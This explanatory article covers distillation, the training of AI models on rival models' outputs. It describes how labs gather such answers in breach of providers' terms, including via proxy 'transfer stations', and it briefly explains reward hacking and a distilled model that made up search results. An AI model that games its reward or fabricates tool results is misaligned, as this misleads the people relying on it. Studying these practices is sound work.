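# Training AI models on rival companies' outputs to gain capability cheaply

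## What it means to train a model on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, mostly to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. A lab can also send questions to a competitor's stronger model, save the answers and train its own model on them, and so gain some of the stronger model's ability without paying for the research and training behind it. Several American companies have accused Chinese labs of doing this, beginning with OpenAI's charge against DeepSeek in 2025.

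### Language models and their training

A large language model, the kind of system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. The process then repeats with the new token included, so a reply of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds.

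A model's computation depends on its weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some companies publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight". The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets customers' programs send requests to the model and receive replies. One request and its reply make up an exchange, the unit companies use to count suspicious traffic.

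Many recent models also write out long step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Their owners often hide the trace or show only a summary. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that Google stopped showing its Gemini models' traces because it feared distillation.

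In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a much smaller collection of example answers, from which the model learns to reply to a question instead of merely continuing a text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program or another model grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes the well-graded ones more likely. Answers from a rival's model fit most directly into supervised fine-tuning, where they replace answers that people would otherwise have to write.

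All of this takes compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 model at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Such figures usually cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, and leave out the earlier experiments and failed runs. Labs use most of their compute for those experiments.

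### Soft-target distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, researchers at Google, named distillation in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The most accurate systems of the time were often ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, but these were too slow and costly to offer to large numbers of users. The researchers wanted one small network that behaved like a whole ensemble.

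The method in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" uses a side effect of ordinary training. A network that classifies images gives a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative. In the paper's example, a network is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information.

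The trouble is that a well-trained network is usually so sure of itself that the wrong answers get almost no probability at all, and a student trained on such numbers would barely register the differences. So Hinton and colleagues soften them. If the network gives option *i* the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where *T* is a number called the temperature, normally 1. Raising *T* flattens the distribution. Take an image of a handwritten 2, and suppose the teacher gives the scores 10, 5 and 1 to the digits 2, 3 and 7, ignoring the other digits:

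| Digit | Teacher's score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.67% | 24.0% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.012% | 10.8% |

The order of the probabilities stays the same, but at the higher temperature the student can learn that this 2 looks much more like a 3 than a 7. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that substantial probability on two labels also suggests that the image lies near the boundary between them.

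The student then trains on a weighted sum of two penalties. Write $p_i$ for the teacher's softened probabilities, $q_i^{(T)}$ for the student's at the same temperature, and $q_c^{(1)}$ for the probability that the student gives to the correct answer at temperature 1. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + \lambda\Big(-\log q_c^{(1)}\Big)$$

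The left-hand term is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The right-hand term is the usual penalty for missing the true label, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when they gave it a considerably lower weight (a small λ). Softening shrinks the corrections from the teacher's probabilities by a factor of about *T*² (25 at *T* = 5). Multiplying by *T*² offsets this, so that changing the temperature doesn't also change the balance between the terms.

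In an experiment on a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The researchers then repeated the training with every 3 removed from the small network's training images. Its built-in tendency to answer "3" was much too low, but after they raised it, the network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s entirely from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when looking at other digits. Handwritten digits are an easy problem, so the scores are weak evidence about modern systems, but the experiment isolates the effect of learning from another model's probabilities well.

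The same method works for a language model, with tokens in place of digits. At every position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and the student learns to match all of these probabilities.

### Training on sampled text

Training a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities requires the teacher's probability for every token at every position. An outsider cannot get these from an ordinary API, which returns the finished text. Some APIs have also reported probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but not the full list. Outsiders instead collect the text and train the student to reproduce it, which is what people now usually mean by distillation.

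The two methods are more alike than they look. When the student trains on sampled text, the penalty at each position is −log *q* for the token the teacher wrote, which is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over many draws, that penalty equals the soft-target term at temperature 1, so the student learns from the same distribution one draw at a time. In the table above, the teacher at temperature 1 would answer "7" about once in 8,000 draws, so a student that saw a few hundred answers would probably never see that one. Sampled text carries much less information per token, but anyone who can buy access can get as much of it as they can pay for. A long worked answer also shows the student a whole way of getting from question to solution, which no single probability does.

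Specialists object to calling training on sampled text "distillation". Epoch AI calls this an abuse of terminology, and Lambert prefers "synthetic data", meaning any training text that a model wrote. His preference is reasonable, because labs use models to clean up, rewrite and grade training data as well as to supply answers for imitation. But companies and journalists still say "distillation", so the 2015 method now has to be called soft-target distillation.

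### Who may train on whose answers

Whether distillation is acceptable depends almost entirely on who owns the teacher model. Few people object when the same company owns both models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese labs of such attacks, acknowledges that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. An owner can also use training methods that outsiders can't. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models by what it called codistillation, in which a small model learns alongside a much larger one that is still in training, and is trained on as much data as the larger one.

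Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can run it privately, generate as many answers as their hardware allows and read the full probabilities, so both forms of distillation are possible. The licence determines what is allowed, and some licences permit practically any use while others attach conditions. An open-weight model can also be the student. DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 model to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

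The disputed case is when a competitor trains on a closed model's answers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern its API, forbid customers from accessing the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) impose a similar ban on individual users, and its contract with business customers includes one with some exceptions.

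Both companies also agree that the customer owns the outputs, even though both restrict how the outputs are used. The restriction is a promise the customer makes as a condition of access. A customer may publish Claude's answers, sell them or build them into a product, and breaks the contract only by using them for the forbidden purpose. Anthropic's remedies are therefore those of a supplier. It can suspend or end the account, and its terms require binding arbitration of disputes.

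It is not always clear which models count as competing. Anthropic's customer help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows training on Claude's answers for tools such as sentiment analysers, summarisers and content classifiers, but not for general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The same page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models" without qualification, which read literally would cover summarisers too. Presumably Anthropic means only competing models, but a careful customer would want written confirmation.

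Such clauses are not new, and companies have seldom enforced them. Lambert recalls that academics and open-model developers in the United States worried about them a good deal in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded during 2024. He knows of no action against any of the smaller developers. Chinese labs face a broader restriction, at least from Anthropic, which does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. They are not allowed that access, whatever they do with the answers.

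### Why a lab with little compute wants a rival's answers

Epoch AI's essay opens with the claim that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two prominent Chinese labs, combined. Epoch AI's breakdown of the three companies' spending narrowly supports this. It puts Anthropic's compute spending at $6.8 billion for the year, with $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. MiniMax spent about $180 million on compute in the first nine months, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, spent about $192 million in the first six. At the same pace for a full year, the two would have spent roughly $620 million, which makes the ratio about eleven to one. The ratio was lower if their spending rose in the later months. For research and training alone, which matters most for catching up, the ratio is a little over seven to one.

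The figures for the two sides of the comparison also differ in quality. The Chinese figures come from documents both companies had to publish when they listed their shares. Anthropic's come from press reports of its internal projections, and Epoch AI calls its own estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. Dollars are only a rough measure of FLOP, because companies pay different prices for chips and cloud services.

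The gap has very probably widened since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* gives $296.9 million for all research and development, more than double the year before, and $95.8 million for the cost of sales. Even if all of that had gone on compute, MiniMax would have spent about a fiftieth as much per quarter as Anthropic, compared with about a twenty-eighth on the 2025 figures.

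A lab this far behind could try to invent better methods than its richer competitors or copy theirs, but Epoch AI doubts that either would close a tenfold gap. The richer labs also have excellent researchers, have more compute for testing ideas, and can read the poorer labs' papers. Buying answers from the strongest models helps the poorer lab more than the richer ones, which already have those models.

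Lambert describes training on another model's outputs as a way of getting more compute. Chinese labs have restricted access to advanced chips, and some have more money than they can spend on them. An API lets a lab pay as it goes to use another company's chips, and he thinks getting into a "banned" API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. American groups short of hardware do something similar with whatever compute they can get. For the open model Olmo 3, his team generated synthetic data using donated cloud credits and millions of processor-hours on a government supercomputer. Reinforcement learning at scale still needs the student model's own attempts, and generating those takes most of the compute in that stage, so a lab can't avoid that work by buying another model's answers.

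When a lab buys answers from another company's model to train its own, it benefits from the compute used to generate those answers and to train the teacher model. The compute-equivalent gain measures this benefit as how many times more of its own compute the lab would have needed to reach the same result without the teacher. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the gain is several-fold. A lab that reports the FLOP of its final training run leaves out the teacher's compute, so even an accurate figure can mislead readers who take it as the compute needed to build such a model from scratch.

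## How a rival model's answers become training data

### Questions, answers and checks

A lab that trains on a rival's answers first chooses its questions, which determine what its own model can learn. Labs tend to ask about skills that model lacks, such as competition mathematics or repairing faulty code. Anthropic published an approximate example of a prompt that it received in tens of thousands of variations. The prompt, which on its own looks like ordinary office work, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to back its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning.

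The most useful questions are ones with answers a computer can check. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions trained Alibaba models on answers from OpenAI's o1 series, the first widely known reasoning models. They started with olympiad-level mathematics problems, some from public collections and some of their own. They removed every problem that needed a picture, lacked a labelled answer or asked for a proof, and kept those with a number as the answer. Software can compare two numbers instantly, but checking a written proof takes a capable reader.

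Next, the lab sends the questions to the teacher and saves the replies. Access is simple if the teacher is an open-weight model or its owner permits the use. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, lists ways companies get access that the owner forbids: the model owners' own APIs, cloud providers, aggregators that resell access to models, proxy services known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions that teams of developers share.

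The number of answers a lab needs varies widely. Huang and colleagues point to the earlier LIMA project, which got strong results from 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. In Interconnects, Lambert assumes that each exchange in the campaigns Anthropic reported used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that rate, buying 20 billion tokens from an API would take 800,000 to 2 million exchanges. A lab pays for the answers once and can train on them as often as it likes. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a former Alibaba engineer described this reuse as the attraction for Chinese developers who are short of computing power.

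Some of the teacher's answers will be wrong, so labs often ask for several answers to each question and keep only those that reach the known result, a procedure called rejection sampling. This yields good solutions even to problems the teacher usually gets wrong. If a teacher solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, eight attempts give a 94% chance of at least one correct solution.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such checks in detail, though the teacher was DeepSeek's own model. For mathematics, the researchers used a program that recognises when two expressions are equal, and they dropped answers that repeated themselves or mixed languages. For programming, they gathered 7,655 competition problems but did not have the original tests, so they had an older DeepSeek model write programs that generated candidate tests. They then used known correct solutions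 to remove faulty tests, and known wrong solutions to select the tests that catch errors.

These checks test only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning passes. Open-ended writing has no correct answer to compare against, so labs score the responses instead. Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

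### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

The answers that survive go into supervised fine-tuning. Write $x$ for a question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the teacher's answer. At each position the student reads the question and the teacher's answer so far, and gives some probability $q$ to the token that the teacher wrote next. The loss for one example is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

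A position adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. The question's tokens usually add nothing, because the student needs to learn to answer questions, not write them. A lab that already does supervised fine-tuning needs no new software for this training.

A weakness of this method is that the student continues from the teacher's text during training but from its own text afterwards. If it wrote something unlike the training examples once in every thousand tokens on average, it would finish an 8,000-token answer without such a slip only about once in 3,000 attempts. Most slips do no harm, but a student that has only read flawless solutions has had no practice in recovering from the harmful ones. Examples in which the teacher notices a mistake and goes back are therefore especially valuable, and Huang and colleagues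 selected such answers for one of their training runs.

Training on good answers doesn't always improve the student model. Lambert reports that researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. He regards fitting a teacher's outputs into a lab's existing training as a research problem in itself.

### The Shanghai experiment

Huang and colleagues did two training runs, with different student models and different data. Reuters described the run with about 5,000 answers from o1 and 10,750 final examples, but the paper's headline claim about mathematics comes from the other run.

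For the mathematics run, the researchers started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba mathematics model with 72 billion weights. They first used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to make existing solutions longer and more detailed, with the final answer marked in a standard way. They fine-tuned the student on these rewritten solutions to accustom it to long answers, then fine-tuned it again on the long solutions they had collected from OpenAI's reasoning model. They gave the number of those examples only as "tens of thousands", and they used no reinforcement learning. Citing OpenAI's terms of use, they said they would not publish the distillation in full, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly.

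They tested the student model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% | 9,083 |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% | 9,903 |
| Student (72 billion weights) | 13 of 30 | 87.2% | 8,016 |

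The claim of "surpassing O1-preview" in the paper's subtitle rests on a lead of one AIME problem. The test had only 30 problems, so chance alone could easily move a score by two or three. The teacher was also probably not o1-preview. Huang and colleagues usually write just "O1", but they label the student's scores as those of a distilled o1-mini, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, also identifies o1-mini as the teacher. If so, the student solved eight fewer problems than its teacher. The comparison also omits Qwen2.5-Math-72B's score before the training, so it can't show how much of the result came from OpenAI's answers.

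For the other run, the researchers selected about 5,000 of the collected answers that contained reflection and self-correction. GPT-4o mini translated these into Chinese, which produced a mixed set of 10,750 questions and answers. All of the examples were mathematics. The student this time was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and the researchers did measure it before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
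|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions from Auto-J, expert rating | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-ended questions from LIMA, expert rating | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Short factual questions in English (SimpleQA) | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| Factual questions in Chinese (ChineseFactEval) | 69.08 | 62.65 |
| Questions with a misleading answer in the prompt | 89.70 | 92.65 |
| Safety of answers (WildSafety) | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The student model's gains are mostly in how it answers. Three experts rated answers to 100 open-ended questions, which the researchers had adapted towards long-term planning, and preferred the fuller answers. The student's factual knowledge did not improve. It sometimes wrote as though it were using a search engine it didn't have, and made up the results. Its safety score on WildSafety fell although none of the training examples were unsafe, and the researchers attributed this to the lack of explicit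 safety training in the data.

### Grading, cleaning and practice tasks

A teacher model can also help without writing text for the student to imitate. Anthropic says that some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics (lists of criteria), which made it a reward model, a model whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues describe how this works using one of DeepSeek's own models as the judge. They gave DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model, a question with two candidate answers and asked which was better. They asked four times for each pair, randomizing the order of the answers because judges of this kind tend to favor one position. They kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and matched the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the judge's bias toward long answers would not carry over. They then trained a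 separate reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

Training the reward model took at least 264,000 judgements, after which DeepSeek could run it as often as it liked. A lab could train a reward model on a rival model's judgements in the same way. Paying the rival to grade every answer while the student trains would take far more requests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model that learned by reinforcement alone, made about 5.3 million attempts in training. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers during training, because its access to Claude was so scattered.

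A model's judgement is also easier to exploit than a rule. During training, the student can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Guo and colleagues used only rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic. They used the reward model's scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

Cleaning data is a more common use, according to Lambert. A lab takes text it already has, such as web pages or old solutions, and uses a strong model to tidy, rewrite or sort it. He describes this as using a lot of compute to get a few high-quality tokens. GPT-4o mini did this on a small scale when it rewrote the solutions in the Shanghai mathematics run.

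For tool use and coding, the useful training data is a record of a whole working session. The rival model receives a task, issues a command, reads what the computer returns, and decides what to do next, perhaps dozens of times before it finishes. The student model learns to reproduce those decisions, with the computer's replies serving only as context. In a February 2026 paper that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

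A teacher model can also write the tasks that a student model trains on. Anthropic says some labs used Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. The student then attempts the tasks itself instead of imitating Claude's solutions.

### Why the student has to make its own attempts

Reinforcement learning is the stage that a lab can't replace with a rival's answers. DeepSeek's version had the student write 16 attempts at each question. For mathematics, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the correct one and 0 if it did not, with a separate reward for keeping to the required format. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the other attempts at the same question:

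$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, but limits how much the student can change at once. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all keep to the format, each correct attempt gets an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong instead, every reward is the same and the student learns nothing about how to solve the question.

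A teacher's examples help a student succeed often enough to benefit from reinforcement learning. A student that solves a question once in a hundred tries has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If supervised fine-tuning raises its success rate to 15 in a hundred, the chance becomes 93%, and reinforcement learning has successes to build on for most questions. Thinking Machines, an American company, seems to have done something like this openly. It pretrained its Inkling model itself, and then, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to start supervised fine-tuning.

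The teacher's answers cannot replace the student's own attempts. The algorithm weights each attempt by comparing the probability the student now gives it with the probability it had when it was written. The lab has both numbers for the student's attempts, but a rival's API usually does not return the probability its model gave an answer. Even with that number, this weighting becomes unreliable over thousands of tokens when the two models differ much. A teacher's answer also contains none of the student's habitual mistakes, so the algorithm cannot use it to discourage them.

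Starting from a teacher's answers isn't strictly necessary either. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek's pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternatives. But it also mixed English and Chinese in its working, wrote text that was hard to read, and improved little at ordinary writing.

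To fix this, DeepSeek gave the next model a small supervised start. By its own account, it built the training examples from R1-Zero's attempts. People rewrote some of them in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. An early version of R1 trained on these examples followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7 against 46.6 on one test, but its AIME score fell to 59.0%. Later training, mostly on reasoning problems, brought its AIME score back up to 79.8%. The model got its mathematical ability from reinforcement learning.

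R1-Zero is imperfect evidence for this. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in the pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the pretrained model may have learned indirectly, though they say they did not include these answers deliberately. They also credit the large amount of mathematics and code in that data with enabling the model to produce plausible attempts. So R1-Zero shows that a lab can skip the supervised start, but not that a model with no trace of another model's text would have done equally well. A lab without a teacher can also sample many attempts from its own model, fine-tune on the correct ones and repeat. That takes more compute, since most early attempts are wasted.

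In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert sees a teacher model as most useful when another model starts learning a subject where it is weak. His example is a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A lab could collect questions, get a leading model's answers, and use them for a first round of supervised fine-tuning. He stresses that the lab would still have to generate and filter more data, and then do extensive reinforcement learning, before its model came near strong Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

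### Whether text alone counts as distillation

Lambert also writes, in Interconnects, that the technical form of knowledge distillation is impossible through an API. He means soft-target distillation, so the claim does not clear the labs accused of distilling Claude or GPT from outside, and the same essay treats training on API text as ordinary practice. His later Interconnects essay *The distillation panic* uses the word in its everyday sense and counts preference data and the checking of answers as forms of distillation. In that sense, the Shanghai researchers distilled an OpenAI model, although they saw none of its probabilities and so could not have distilled it in the 2015 sense.

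Much of the argument over whether an API permits distillation is therefore about what "distillation" means. In ordinary training, a student that gets text without probabilities probably loses less than the strict definition suggests. At many positions in a text, the teacher gives nearly all the probability to one token, so that token gives the student almost as much information as the whole list of probabilities would. The list is more useful where the probability is spread over several tokens.

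Full probabilities are also awkward to use. According to *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, a developer must either run the large teacher alongside the student throughout training, which is slow and expensive, or store the teacher's scores in advance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the scores for a 20-billion-token dataset would take up about 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes). The simplest form of the method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies often don't do. DeepSeek had access to every probability its R1 model produced, but it still trained the smaller Qwen models on R1's written answers.

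The lack of probabilities does rule out on-policy distillation, which would be very useful to a rival. In this method, the student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer. The student gets a correction at each step, whereas reinforcement learning would give it one score for the whole answer. According to the Nous Research post, Google used this method in training its Gemma models. An outsider whose API returns only finished text can ask the teacher to grade the student's answer or write a better one, but can't get this token-by-token correction.

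The everyday meaning of "distillation" is also hard to apply when a lab uses a rival's outputs indirectly. Lambert describes a lab that uses GPT's outputs to train a small tool for turning PDF files into clean text, prepares a large body of documents with it, and trains a new model on them from scratch. He asks whether that model is distilled from GPT. It plainly isn't under the 2015 definition, but the everyday meaning gives no clear answer.

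## How much ability passes from teacher to student

Researchers can measure what a teacher's answers contribute by training the same student with and without them and giving both versions the same test. Few published experiments do exactly this, and the results vary widely with the size of the student and the difficulty of the test. In mathematics, at least, most of them show that a student gains more from a teacher's worked solutions than from its answers alone.

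### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023 a Stanford team made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on 52,000 instructions paired with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) describes Alpaca's ability to follow instructions as comparable to GPT-3.5's. Vicuna, a similar model from the same year, was trained on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing site. Its developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

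Both judgements were mostly about how good the answers looked. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that models trained this way had picked up ChatGPT's style much more than its ability. People who compared the answers rated the imitators as competitive with ChatGPT, but on tests of knowledge and problem-solving the imitators barely improved unless their training examples had covered that kind of task. The Shanghai researchers later saw a milder version of the same gap between style and ability, when experts preferred their student's fuller answers although it knew no more facts than before.

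The student probably picks up the teacher's style more easily than its knowledge or reasoning because all 52,000 answers display the teacher's tone and layout, while any one fact may appear in a single answer. A short answer to a hard question also leaves out how the teacher reached it.

### The students of DeepSeek's R1

A teacher that writes out its reasoning gives the student more to learn from. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained a model called Orca on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. The best-known experiment with long reasoning traces is DeepSeek's, from January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo and colleagues, describes fine-tuning six open-weight models on 800,000 samples written by R1. Four of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family. The students went through the data two or three times. According to Epoch AI, each sample was around 5,000 tokens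 long. That makes about 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what Lambert's team used for the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3.

The table compares the students' scores with those of R1 and GPT-4o. AIME 2024 and MATH500 are the math tests the Shanghai researchers used. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
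|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
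| GPT-4o, for comparison | not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

Even the smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. On GPQA, though, that student scored only 9 points above guessing, about a fifth of the 46-point margin of its teacher, R1. The student with 32 billion weights scored 37 points above guessing, about four-fifths of R1's margin. A plausible reason is that a small model can learn ways of working through a problem, such as trying a case and checking it, but has too few weights to store the facts of physics, chemistry and biology. MATH500 hardly separates the students, since all but the smallest scored between 89% and 95%.

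R1 has about 670 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, so the table counts its active weights. On that count, the 32-billion-weight student is nearly as big as its teacher, so its good scores are weak evidence that ability survives a large reduction in size. Epoch AI's essay expresses doubt that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

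The comparison across sizes is also a little rough, because the two smallest Qwen students started from models Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, while the two larger ones started from general models. The 70-billion Llama student did no better on AIME than a Qwen student less than half its size, so the choice of starting model matters as well as the number of weights. DeepSeek's comparison omits the six models' scores from before the training.

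In a note to its discussion of these results, Epoch AI writes that the students had access to R1's token probabilities. That looks like a mistake, because *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on R1's text, the kind of material an outsider can buy. The students' results are therefore a fair guide to what a rival could gain from a teacher that shows its full reasoning trace, but they overestimate the gain when the owner hides it.

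A more informative comparison uses two models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Guo and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning alone, with no teacher, for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, over five million in total. It scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The other, trained on 800,000 samples from R1, scored 72.6%, 62.1% and 57.2%. So at this size, training on R1's text improved the model more than long reinforcement learning did, though R1 had itself needed long reinforcement learning to be able to write that text.

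The advantage may be larger for smaller students. DeepSeek's early attempts to train models of 7 and 16 billion weights by reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gains on AIME, because the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with a Qwen mathematics model of 7 billion weights reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. R1's student of the same size reached 55.5%, but it started from a newer model, so not all of that difference comes from the teacher.

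It is less clear what the students learned. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang, which found that copied style accounts for much of the reasoning gain in distilled models. They wrote a synthetic dataset in which every response followed the same systematic layout. Students trained on it improved more than students trained on the original reasoning of a stronger model. Style here means more than tone, since a layout that makes a model split a problem into steps and check them can raise its score. A student can therefore gain a great deal by learning to use abilities it already had.

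### Small students and easy tests

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) directly compared training a student on its teacher's working with training it on the answers alone. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, and the teachers were three recent commercial models. The tests were GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems, and MATH, the larger collection of competition problems from which MATH500 comes. The main experiments used about 5,000 training questions for each test, and the results are averages over three training runs.

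| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Text from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Text from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain came from the teachers' step-by-step working. On MATH, most of it came from the questions and answers alone, and the teachers' working added between 1 and 5 points.

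The rise from under 1% to over 50% doesn't mean that half of a frontier model's ability passed to the student. A model that scores under 1% on primary-school sums probably fails because it has never learned to answer in the form the grading program expects, not because it can't do arithmetic. A few thousand worked examples teach it to write out its steps and mark the result. Question-and-answer pairs also teach the form, but they teach the student to give a number without writing out the steps.

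Allouah and colleagues did most of their work with a much weaker teacher than the commercial models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's text. With that teacher, the same student reached about 57% on GSM8K, slightly more than with any of the three commercial models, and about 15% on MATH, where only Claude's text did better. The comparison isn't exact, because the open-weight teacher gave its full traces, while the commercial models gave summaries, according to Allouah and colleagues. Still, these tests can't measure what is special about Claude if a 7-billion-parameter teacher does about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

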